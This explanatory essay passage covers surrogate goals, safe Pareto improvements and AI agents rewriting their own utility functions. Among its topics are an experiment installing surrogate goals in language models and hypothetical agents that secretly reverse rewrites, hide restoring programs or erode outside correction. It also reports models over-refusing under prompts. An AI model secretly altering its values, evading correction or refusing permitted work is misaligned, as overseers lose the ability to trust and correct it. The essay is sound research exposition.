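Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackmailer demands 10 points from the agent and threatens to do 30 points of harm if it refuses. The agent pays 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it refuses, and he carries out the threat and loses 10 points by doing so. The agent then adopts a surrogate goal that he can attack instead. He would also lose 10 points by attacking it, and V gives that attack a penalty of 30 points.

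| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss by U if it pays | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's loss by U if it refuses | 30 | 0 |
| Agent's average loss by U | 14 | 8 |
| Agent's average loss by U' | 14 | 14 |
| Blackmailer's average gain | 6 | 6 |

The agent is no better off as measured by U', because it minds an attack on the surrogate goal as much as the original harm. It therefore still pays 80% of the time, and the blackmailer loses nothing by changing his target. The saving of 6 exists only as measured by U, which the agent uses when it decides whether to rewrite itself.

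An agent that always paid would lose only 10, and a surrogate goal would not reduce that loss. But an agent may refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff, or because refusing some of the time discourages larger demands, as Yudkowsky proposed for unfair offers. The surrogate goal makes refusing 20% of the time better than always paying, as measured by U.

The agent still loses 8 to extortion. Baumann presents surrogate goals as a remedy only for the harm of carried-out threats, and expects people to combine them with other defences. A penalty for paying is meant to make threats useless, which leaves the blackmailer worse off, whereas a surrogate goal leaves his prospects unchanged. The agent also doesn't need to know how strong the blackmailer's position is. To buy him off in advance with a fixed sum, it would have to estimate how he would otherwise have behaved.

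### Making the threat move

The blackmailer chooses which goal to threaten. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that if the agent cares equally about the original goal and the surrogate, he has no reason to prefer threatening the surrogate. To give him a reason, the agent could commit to giving in slightly less often to threats against the original goal. But a blackmailer who has never heard of surrogate goals would still threaten the original goal, and the agent would then refuse more often than it used to.

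Baumann also says that the surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals, so he picks an object that rarely occurs by chance. Specifying a temperature or an irregular shape would make it even rarer. It would be better still if the penalty applied only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is as hard here as it was for a penalty on paying blackmailers.

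The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original one. Preventing murder would be a poor choice for Alice, because a death threat would target both goals. Even when the goals are separate, Bob may threaten both to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests a penalty that grows without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere, without adding a death threat.

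Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he wrongly thinks she is pretending, he threatens her life and she responds as she would have before the change, so she is no worse off. But once she has changed, she has a reason to keep the new goal secret, because under U' a threat against it is as bad as a threat to her life. Baumann concludes that she should announce the change before she makes it. People who build AI systems could avoid this problem by giving the systems a surrogate goal from the start.

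A surrogate goal is harder to make credible if it must not interfere with the agent's other goals. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does. Someone who avoids danger every day gives plenty of evidence of wanting to live, but a surrogate goal that never affects behaviour leaves no such evidence. The agent could pursue the surrogate goal a little to provide some. In the example, each threat that moves to the surrogate goal saves 6 points, so an agent that expects one threat a year could sacrifice up to 6 points a year to provide this evidence.

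Finally, the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive, which Baumann calls being threatener-neutral. If killing is illegal and casting platinum is not, people who would never have made a death threat may threaten to cast the sphere. The agent now loses 8 per threat instead of 14, so it benefits only if the number of threats rises by less than 75%. If the change instead hurts threateners, they may punish the agent to discourage others from doing the same. They would direct the punishment at the original goal, because an agent deciding whether to change still judges the outcome by that goal.

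Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. A solid platinum sphere of the size Baumann describes would weigh nearly 900 kg, so few people could make one today, but better mining might make it easy. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to attack as the original does, or a rule that picks a suitable goal for each situation. An agent might also declare that it cares about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out the details. But nobody can threaten a goal that hasn't been determined, so threateners might go back to threatening the original one.

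Agents may also need to coordinate their surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, so Bob may prefer the death threat. Shared surrogate goals would fix this but could expose people to threats that previously concerned only others. Baumann's ideal is a distance-preserving mapping from original goals to surrogate goals, so that people with similar original goals also have similar surrogate goals. He sees no obvious way for agents to agree on one, and some might gain by departing from it.

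### When the threatener knows more than the agent

The agent can't match the two threats exactly if only the blackmailer knows how much he would lose by carrying out each one. Baumann proposes making the surrogate goal a somewhat more attractive target, so that the blackmailer still prefers it when his private information favours the original. A tiny concession would be enough if the agent had full information, but without it the agent has to weigh the chance of redirecting the threat against a weaker bargaining position.

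*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses Nash's bargaining solution to measure that weakness. Suppose the target loses T and the threatener loses C if the threat is carried out, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the threat's credibility. The target then pays R = α(T − C)/2 to settle, which is the formula from the $100 bargain multiplied by α. For a fully credible threat with T = 30 and C = 10, R is 10, the payment in the example. At that credibility, each point by which C is lower for the surrogate threat raises the payment by half a point.

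Suppose half of all blackmailers would lose 2 points less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the original, the other half would lose 2 points more, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the payment stays at 10, only the first half change their target, and the agent loses an average of 11. The agent could instead make the surrogate goal easier to attack, reducing every blackmailer's loss by slightly over 2 points, so that they all prefer it to the original target. The payment then rises to about 11, but the agent's average loss falls to 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. This concession is worthwhile here, but it would have to be larger if the blackmailers' losses varied more.

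### Threats that would do good if carried out

An agent could go further and adopt the surrogate goal of preventing something that U favours. Suppose the event it now wants to prevent is worth 5 points under U. In the example, the agent would then lose 10 points when it pays and gain 5 when the blackmailer carries out his threat, an average loss of 8 − 1 = 7. Miller and colleagues give the example of green paperclips. An agent whose original function counts paperclips of every colour could give itself an aversion to green ones, and a blackmailer who carried out a threat against it would then have to make some paperclips.

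Interference is a greater danger in this version. An agent that hated green paperclips under all circumstances would refuse to make them even when green wire was the cheapest, and might destroy those it already had. Baumann thinks a dormant penalty might solve this, but considers this version especially brittle.

He also mentions a related construction by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a function gives 1 to one excellent outcome, B₁, −1 to another, B₂, and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, an agent that maximised this function would bring about something excellent, and so would an enemy that minimised it.

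### The temptation to refuse more often

After the rewrite, the agent does not want to become tougher, because by U' it would suffer from an attack on the surrogate goal. But anyone who still judges by U would like it to refuse every surrogate threat. For example, a company that uses such an agent loses 10 each time the agent pays and nothing each time it refuses. If the company makes the agent always refuse, a blackmailer who knows this expects to lose 10 by threatening the surrogate goal. He goes back to threatening the original goal, and the company's losses return to 14.

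DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The insurance itself doesn't raise anyone's demands, but a person who expects to have it may start from a higher demand, and others who foresee this will not take part.

This can happen without any planning if companies simply keep whichever agents perform best. Suppose a share s of blackmailers have switched to surrogate threats. Measured by U, an agent that refuses 20% of the time loses an average of 14 − 6s, and one that always refuses loses 30(1 − s), so the agent that always refuses does better once s is above two-thirds. As such agents spread, blackmailers who can't tell them from the others have less and less reason to threaten the surrogate goal.

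A blackmailer who can tell which agents take surrogate threats seriously will use surrogate threats against those agents and original threats against the rest. A company known for using the first, milder kind of agent then loses 8 per threat, while its competitors face the original threats. Selection works against surrogate goals mainly where agents can hide how tough they are.

An agent that rewrites itself and makes all its later decisions by U' also avoids the temptation, as do delegates whose pay depends on the modified scores. Two companies in a dispute could each hire a lawyer and contract to pay them on a scale that counts the harmless outcome as a serious loss. Even if the lawyers knew the outcome was harmless, they would have no reason to be unusually stubborn. The companies could get around the arrangement by hiring more stubborn lawyers than they otherwise would, which is harder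 if they use the lawyers they already have.

DiGiovanni describes two standards that an agent might have to meet before others would cooperate. An agent meets participation independence if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side not taken part. It meets foreknowledge independence if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% of the prize whether or not the other side joins meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out. Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence, the stricter standard, important, but the argument for it is still unclear, and one of the agenda's aims is to find out whether an agent needs to meet it.

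If it does, timing matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal and then decides how to bargain will judge the consequences by U'. If it fixes its demands first, it does so expecting threats to do no damage. Oesterheld gives the example of a person who plans to hand his resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years, and who makes many other decisions differently in the meantime because he knows this. Baumann notes that an updateless agent can take surrogate threats seriously without the rewrite, because doing so is the best policy by U. It would still need to follow that policy in all the other decisions that affect how it bargains.

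### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 to safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties play a game that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have played originally. In DiGiovanni's notation, p is the strategies the parties would have used and f(p) is the strategies they use after the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in the range considered, each party's payoff from f(p) is at least its payoff from p.

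In their original model, people send delegates to play on their behalf and cannot assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the model with two parties whose delegates might go to war over a territory. The parties can tell the delegates to accept a lottery instead, which gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war.

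Say the territory is worth 100 to each side, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, and the first side would win 60% of the time. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first side and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. The lottery is worth 60 to the first side and 40 to the second. Each side therefore gains 20 if the delegates would have fought, and nothing changes if they would have reached a deal. The two sides don't have to agree on a fair division or estimate how likely a war is, but they do have to estimate each side's chance of winning one.

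A surrogate goal has nearly the same property. The blackmailer makes the same demand and gets the same payments, but the agent suffers less when it refuses. In DiGiovanni's version, carrying out the surrogate threat also hurts the blackmailer very slightly less, so he gains a little too. DiGiovanni describes a more general condition, concession equivalence, which an agent can meet without changing its goals. The agent must be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would hurt the threatener very slightly more to carry out.

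People may already do something like this. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which warriors of the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. Baumann wonders whether anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book works as a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion, though he doubts that anybody chose it for that purpose. If more deliberate examples are rare, that may be partly because people struggle to bind themselves or to act convincingly as if they cared about something harmless.

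The requirement that no party be worse off covers only the players. Two firms that replaced a price war with a harmless substitute would both gain, at their customers' expense. The definition also doesn't explain why the parties should choose a particular safe improvement. DiGiovanni restates a gap that Oesterheld found in the 2022 argument. Everyone does at least as well when the delegates play the modified game as when they play the true one, but a party might do better still if they played a different modified game.

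### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for conditions under which each party would choose such an improvement for itself. They use program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. In 1984, the economist R. Preston McAfee described a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, much as the divorcing couple's flexible lawyers cooperated only with each other.

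Programs of this kind can still clash. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may think the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on its user's favourite slot. Both then submit inflexible programs, a good choice given their mistaken beliefs, and they never meet.

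A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. It computes what the two defaults would do together. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, each plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, each plays its default. In the Scheduling Game, both programs might propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, which gives each person a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

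DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken a player's position if each player is certain that the others won't punish that willingness. Not punishing it means that, if renegotiation fails, the other player's program treats the renegotiating program just as it would have treated that program's default. If the two proposals match, both players gain. Otherwise the defaults decide the outcome, as they would have without renegotiation.

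But the proposals have to match, and each player may prefer a different improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer had called this the selection problem. The 2025 paper partly solves it by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players have no reason to bargain over the rule, because they can get the same result under another rule by changing their sets.

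The sets guarantee each player a payoff called the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the Scheduling Game it is 1 for each person. If a player's program would otherwise end up below this minimum against some opponent, the player can add outcomes to its set that give both sides at least their minimum. These outcomes must give the opponent no more than its own minimum or what it was already getting, whichever is higher. The opponent therefore can't gain by bargaining harder to get them.

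The additions have to depend on the opponent's program. A player that always included the minimum might settle there with an opponent who would have agreed to the player's favourite outcome. The paper's Theorem 3 shows that, by its own beliefs, each player does at least as well by making the additions, provided the sets are conditional and, again, nobody expects punishment. If players break ties in favour of adding outcomes, they all get at least the minimum.

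The guarantee can still be small. In the $80 game, where the possible splits are 50–50, 80–20 and 20–80, the minimum is $20 each. Two agents that both insist on $80 would get at least that instead of nothing, though they might waste the other $60. If they could divide the $100 in any way, each agent's worst Pareto-optimal outcome would give everything to the other, so the minimum would be $0. The guarantee then wouldn't help agents that only failed to agree. But if they had also made threats that would leave them with −5 and −25, it would bring both back to at least 0. The guarantee protects them from destroying value but doesn't determine who gets the money. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can't always count on more than the minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

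### What the Center on Long-Term Risk treats as unsolved

An agent that has rewritten itself to abhor any share below $80 would also reject $20, so it has to leave room for renegotiation when it makes the commitment. DiGiovanni's agenda is largely about the risk that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone needs them. He expects advanced systems to use such improvements by default, but he is not confident enough to ignore the risk.

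One of his examples is a developer who forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human.

He also lists weak points in the 2025 result. It assumes that players commit independently of each other, whereas a real agent might announce its commitment early to influence the others. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but the researchers still have to check it. The result also assumes that players expect no punishment for using safe Pareto improvements, but an opponent might bargain harder against all agents that use them, regardless of how they use them.

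The published algorithm also has a flaw. It offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same general type of program, even one that has become more aggressive because it can rely on that offer. Making the offer only if the opponent does not bargain harder seems to be an easy fix, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

Verification may be the greatest practical obstacle. In a program game, each player can see whether the other's program has raised its demands by checking how it would have responded to a different opponent. This is much harder to establish outside such a model. DiGiovanni suggests that if an owner hands over all the bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, others could perhaps only need to confirm that the agent has that goal, but he treats this as an open question.

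The Center also plans to test whether current AI models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they understand the idea when somebody explains it. DiGiovanni reports that the models the Center has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about it, even with a lot of background material, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models surrogate goals, which they believe nobody had done before. The goal was to prevent people from burning money. They wanted a model to give in to "do this or I'll burn $100" exactly as often as it would to "do this or I'll spend $100 on harming you".

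The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

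The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and counted how often the model gave in. They first had to adjust the instructions, because some models in early trials never gave in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt one, and gives examples of the different kinds of threat.
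- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
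- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations so that the model deciding whether to give in never learns that the real threat was harmless. The researchers worried that a model that knew this would be tempted to refuse more often, since refusing could do the user no real damage.

The main measure was the squared difference between the model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat after the change and its chance of giving in to the ordinary threat before it. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, the three-step procedure a slightly larger one, and the prompt a much larger one. The ranking was the same for every model. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step procedure yielded answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

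The researchers also checked that the surrogate goal did not affect other behaviour. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. The table gives the rough average change, in percentage points, in the chance of acting to save the money.

| Method | Match to ordinary threats | Change where nobody makes a threat |
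|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning before the answer | Poor | Just over 5 |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure hardly changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, and generally didn't make them give in more often to pointless ones. They had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt had worse side effects. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with it, mostly because it declined to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores held up, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. The researchers preferred the three-step procedure overall because it had the fewest side effects.

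Small errors could still matter to a threatener. In the blackmail example, suppose the agent refuses surrogate threats 23% of the time and original threats 20% of the time. The blackmailer then gains 7.7 − 2.3 = 5.4 on average from the surrogate threat and 6 from the original, so he threatens the original. To redirect him, attacking the surrogate goal would have to lose him about 7.4 points instead of 10. An average error of 3 percentage points, which the researchers themselves use to illustrate a small deviation, could defeat the purpose unless the blackmailer lost noticeably less by carrying out the surrogate threat.

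The scenarios were also simple, since a model could only give in or refuse and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. If a victim could instead answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. A real threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect. The researchers suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

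The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the poor results with the prompt may not hold for the much more capable systems of 2026. No threatener in the experiment could choose a target, so the experiment tested whether a model treats two threats alike, not whether a threatener would switch from one to the other. The researchers chose the surrogate goal and installed it. None of the models decided to change its own goals or had the chance to change them back.

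## What happens to the modified function afterwards

An agent that can rewrite its utility function once can usually do it again. The modified function, U', gives it no reason to restore the original function, U. But if circumstances change, the agent may find that adopting another function would serve U' better. It judges this second rewrite by U', so the result can be terrible by U.

### A second rewrite that ruins the first

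Miller and colleagues imagine two artificial agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, both adopt a utility function that weights the two products equally, and each expects to end up with more of its favourite. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful newcomer that likes thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

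Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting leads to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, and fighting leads to 50 of each.

| Scored by | Accept | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| U (paperclips only) | 0 | 50 |
| U' (half weight on each) | 150 | 50 |
| The ally's original function (thumbtacks only) | 300 | 50 |

The former paperclip maximiser judges the second rewrite by U', so it accepts, and from then on it tries to rid the world of paperclips. Both rewrites it agreed to were improvements according to the utility function it had at the time.

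If the agent had foreseen the risk, it would have weighed it before joining the alliance. Suppose it would make 60 paperclips alone and 80 in the alliance, but with probability r a newcomer appears who leaves the alliance with none and wouldn't affect the agent alone. Joining is then worth 80(1 − r) by U, which is more than 60 if r is below 1/4. If the agent correctly put r at 5% and the newcomer appeared anyway, it was unlucky but didn't reason badly.

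Much of the damage comes from adding the two goals together, because enough thumbtacks can then make up for having no paperclips. If the allies had multiplied the two numbers instead, they would have fought, since accepting would score 300 × 0 = 0 and fighting would score 50 × 50 = 2,500. But a blackmailer able to destroy either product could then threaten everything they valued. The agent would also have refused if it had given paperclips more than five-sixths of the weight, though its ally would have had little reason to trust so small a change.

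### A clause that protects the original function

Miller and colleagues propose that the agent add a term to U' that assigns a massive disutility to any later rewrite that would leave the agent worse off as measured by U. The agent would then reject the newcomer's goals and end up with 50 paperclips instead of none. Joining the alliance would be worth 80(1 − r) + 50r, so it would be a good idea if r was below 2/3.

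An agent that added such a clause every time would change its function only if the change was an improvement according to every function it had ever had. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent might also limit its later self's freedom to add restrictions, since a later self with other goals could use them to block changes that would be improvements according to U.

The clause can make the agent a less attractive ally. Under the thumbtack maximiser's original function, the newcomer's offer is worth 250 more than a war, but its partner's clause stands in the way. Miller and colleagues also warn that others will trust a rewrite less if the agent's past functions have made that rewrite easier to reverse.

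The effect of the clause depends on how it uses the original function, U. Suppose the allies have won, and the agent could now drop thumbtacks and make 150 paperclips instead of 80 of each product. This would raise U by 70 and lower the modified function, U', by 5. If a rewrite has to be an improvement by both functions, the agent stays loyal. If it only has to be an improvement by U, the agent abandons its ally, and an ally that foresaw this would never have joined. So the clause should use U only to block changes, and the ally has to be able to check that this is all it does.

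The clause also has a gap, because it covers only rewrites. The newcomer could leave the allies' functions alone and offer them 300 thumbtacks to stop making paperclips. The offer is still worth 150 against 50 by U', so the agent takes it. A broader clause against every action that is worse by U would prevent this, but it would also cancel the effect of the original rewrite, because keeping a commitment to an ally often means doing things that score lower by U.

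A clause also may not survive in a real system. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints engineers have verified for one version of a system may fail after the system revises itself.

An agent might also hide a program before the rewrite that later restores U. The modified agent would not want U restored, so it would use resources to look for such a program. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the machine can't rule out that it planted one and then falsified its own memories. It briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too low to justify this.

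Other agents will also suspect that a rewrite may have been secretly reversed, which makes every rewrite less convincing. In the deterrence game, a rival that was 48% sure it faced a retaliator would hold back. If it thought that one rewrite in ten had been secretly reversed, its estimate would fall to 43%, just below the threshold for holding back, and it would attack.

### Whether a surrogate goal lasts

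A surrogate goal draws threats away from what U values, but once the agent has U', it also wants to protect the surrogate. In the Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers adding a term to an AI system's values that makes writing a certain meaningless string on paper the worst possible event. If a fault then reversed the sign of the system's utility function, the system would fill the universe with harmless paper bearing that string. Extortionists would also threaten to write the string.

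Yudkowsky concludes that this would not work. The system would realise that such papers were likely to appear only because its own function singled them out, so it would leave the term out of its successor's function. Baumann adds that the agent might instead repeat the trick and protect the surrogate goal with another one.

In the blackmail example, the surrogate goal reduced the agent's average loss per threat from 14 to 8 as measured by the original function U, but the loss as measured by the modified function U' stayed at 14. A second surrogate would reduce the loss by U' to 8 for the same reason, and the agent would then have a reason to add a third. These additions achieve nothing by U, since the loss is 8 whichever harmless target the blackmailer attacks. They may even do harm, because a blackmailer who can't keep up with the changes may go back to threatening the original goal.

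Deleting the surrogate is less tempting if the agent cares about it exactly as much as about the original goal. After deletion, threats would target the original goal again, and the average loss by U' would still be 14. But suppose an attack on the surrogate scores −40 instead of −30, and the agent still pays 80% of the time. Its average loss by U' is then 16 if it keeps the surrogate and 14 if it deletes the surrogate. Yudkowsky's term is an extreme case of this, because it ranks the papers below everything else.

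Miller and colleagues' protective clause would solve half of the problem. It would forbid deletion, which raises the loss from 8 to 14 as measured by U, but it would allow the endless additions, which make no difference as measured by U.

Yudkowsky considers choosing an event that would probably happen at least once anyway. The system's utility function would then not be the event's only cause, but the term penalizing it would need a small enough weight that the system made only a modest effort to prevent it. This conflicts with Baumann's advice to pick an event that almost never occurs by chance.

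Baumann thinks the agent can avoid the whole problem if it values keeping U' for its own sake, though he is not sure this solution is satisfactory. If the agent expects ten threats, a second surrogate would save it 60 as measured by U', so it must value keeping U' at more than 60 to refuse one. It would then also refuse an unrelated rewrite that gained it 50 as measured by both functions. Baumann acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. Preventing any further change may be a mistake if there are good reasons for change that nobody has discovered yet. He also doesn't know how best to implement the commitment.

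A surrogate goal that stays dormant until somebody makes a threat might be more stable. Baumann thinks an agent still following its original goals would have no incentive to remove the trigger. The trigger saves it 6 points per threat, as measured by U. Once a threat has activated the surrogate, it is too late to redirect that threat to yet another target. But if the surrogate stayed active afterwards, the agent might still want to alter it.

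Baumann also argues that updateless agents don't have this problem, since they can respond to surrogate threats without adding a goal they might later want to protect or delete. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the resolution to decide this way as itself a commitment. An agent that could abandon the resolution would therefore still need a reason to keep it, but it would judge by its original utility function, U, throughout.

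### How small errors grow

So far the agent has always chosen the best option according to its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it makes mistakes. They start from Everitt and colleagues' model, in which a perfectly rational agent modifies itself only in harmless ways. They keep the assumption that neither the agent's utility function nor its environment responds to the modifications themselves, but let the agent's initial choice fall short of the best one by up to ε.

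With a discount factor γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. An error of ε at the start can therefore hide a much larger loss later on. Tětek and colleagues prove that the agent's expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is simply everything the agent could have gained, since it can get at most 1 per step.

For example, if γ is 0.9, the agent can get at most 10. Suppose its error is at most 0.1, or 1% of that maximum. It might modify itself at every step, behave perfectly for 44 steps and get nothing from then on. At the start, this plan looks only 0.097 worse than the best one, so the agent may choose it, but by step 45 it has lost all 10. Tětek and colleagues use a construction like this to show that their bound is nearly exact. If the agent couldn't modify itself and its choices always stayed within 0.1 of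 the best, it would never be more than 0.1 behind.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor. Such an agent never adopts a policy it judges to be worse, so self-modification doesn't make its errors grow. The table applies their formulas with γ = 0.9.

| Imperfection | Largest loss at step 1 | At step 21 | At step 45 |
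|---|---|---|---|
| Initial choice up to 0.1 worse than the best | 0.1 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.005 per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 1 percentage point | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong beliefs can be more harmful at first, but bad choices do more harm in the long run. The decline is slower if the agent is more patient. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% error, the agent takes about 460 steps to lose everything.

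These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The decline matters if the designers care about the distant future and discount it only to make the agent's calculations manageable. It doesn't matter to someone who really discounts the future, because the loss, discounted back to the start, never exceeds ε.

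Like Everitt and colleagues' theorems, this one doesn't cover rewrites meant to influence others. Discounting can still make an agent careless about the protective clause. If the newcomer who hates paperclips arrived at step 45, the agent would lose 50 paperclips, but with γ at 0.9, at the start it would count this as a loss of only about 0.5. It would leave the clause out if the trust lost by including it were worth more than that.

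Outside correction could stop the decline, unless the agent's changes to itself also make that correction less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, can maintain its short-term performance while later feedback affects it less and less.

Some evidence suggests that current AI systems misjudge their own changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly revised themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 101 times, and a blind judge couldn't tell the new version from the previous one at any of the 20 steps the researchers sampled. The judge rated changes by the later GPT-5.1 as worse more often than better. Both models treated a single test conversation as decisive. Words for their core values survived in their instructions to themselves, but the researchers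 caution that this doesn't show that their behaviour stayed aligned. The results fit Tětek and colleagues' assumption that an agent may accept bad changes, but don't show that the losses grow exponentially.

### Competition between many agents

When two agents merge their goals, the total weight they place on each goal can stay the same. The paperclip maximiser gives up half its weight on paperclips, and the thumbtack maximiser takes on the same amount. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences" and expect it in long-lasting coalitions. It depends on a fair exchange, and it fails after the newcomer's threat, when none of the three agents values paperclips at all.

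Miller and colleagues think that much less of the original goals might survive among many competing agents. They set four conditions:

- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose a share p of an agent's utility function serves to influence other agents, for instance by making it a trustworthy ally, and the rest serves its other goals, such as making paperclips. Every day each agent plays a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner. Two partners can cooperate reliably only if their utility functions show that each will cooperate with a partner of the same kind. If a higher p brings in more resources, an agent with a slightly lower p than its neighbours will die. Judged by its original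 function, an agent does better to put a little less weight on paperclips than to die and make none. Every agent reasons this way, so p rises towards 1.

Miller teaches his students the same logic with a story in which Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, destroys a starving city's last food. Voldemort then offers to remove the need to eat from the 70% of inhabitants who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. A binding limit on mutilation would leave the survivors far better off.

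This argument depends mostly on the second condition. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of survival when its p matches its neighbours', and each extra percentage point of p raises that chance by k points. If every agent maximises its chance of survival multiplied by the weight it keeps for its original goal, they all settle at p = 1 − 0.5/k, or at 0 if k is below 0.5.

| Gain in survival per point of weight | Weight on influencing others | Weight left for the original goal |
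|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0% | 100% |
| 1 point | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 95% | 5% |
| 100 points | 99.5% | 0.5% |

So p gets close to 1 only if tiny differences decide who survives. In milder competition, agents might keep most or all of their original goals.

An agent with a high p can also still pursue its original goal in practice. A huge penalty for betraying allies might make up nearly all the weight in its utility function, but if the agent never betrayed anyone, it would never incur the penalty and could spend its spare resources on paperclips. Competition would eliminate the paperclips only if making them used up resources the agent needed to stay alive.

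The agents could also agree on a maximum for p. Miller and colleagues compare this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and are unsure whether the agreement would hold. A rewrite influences others only if they can see it, which makes cheating easier to detect. But an agent might show a forbidden change only to the one neighbour it wanted to influence. Hadfield and Koh raise a related concern about people choosing the preferences of AI agents that bargain for them. They say this might lead to "a 'race to the bottom'" that destroys what the people are bargaining over.

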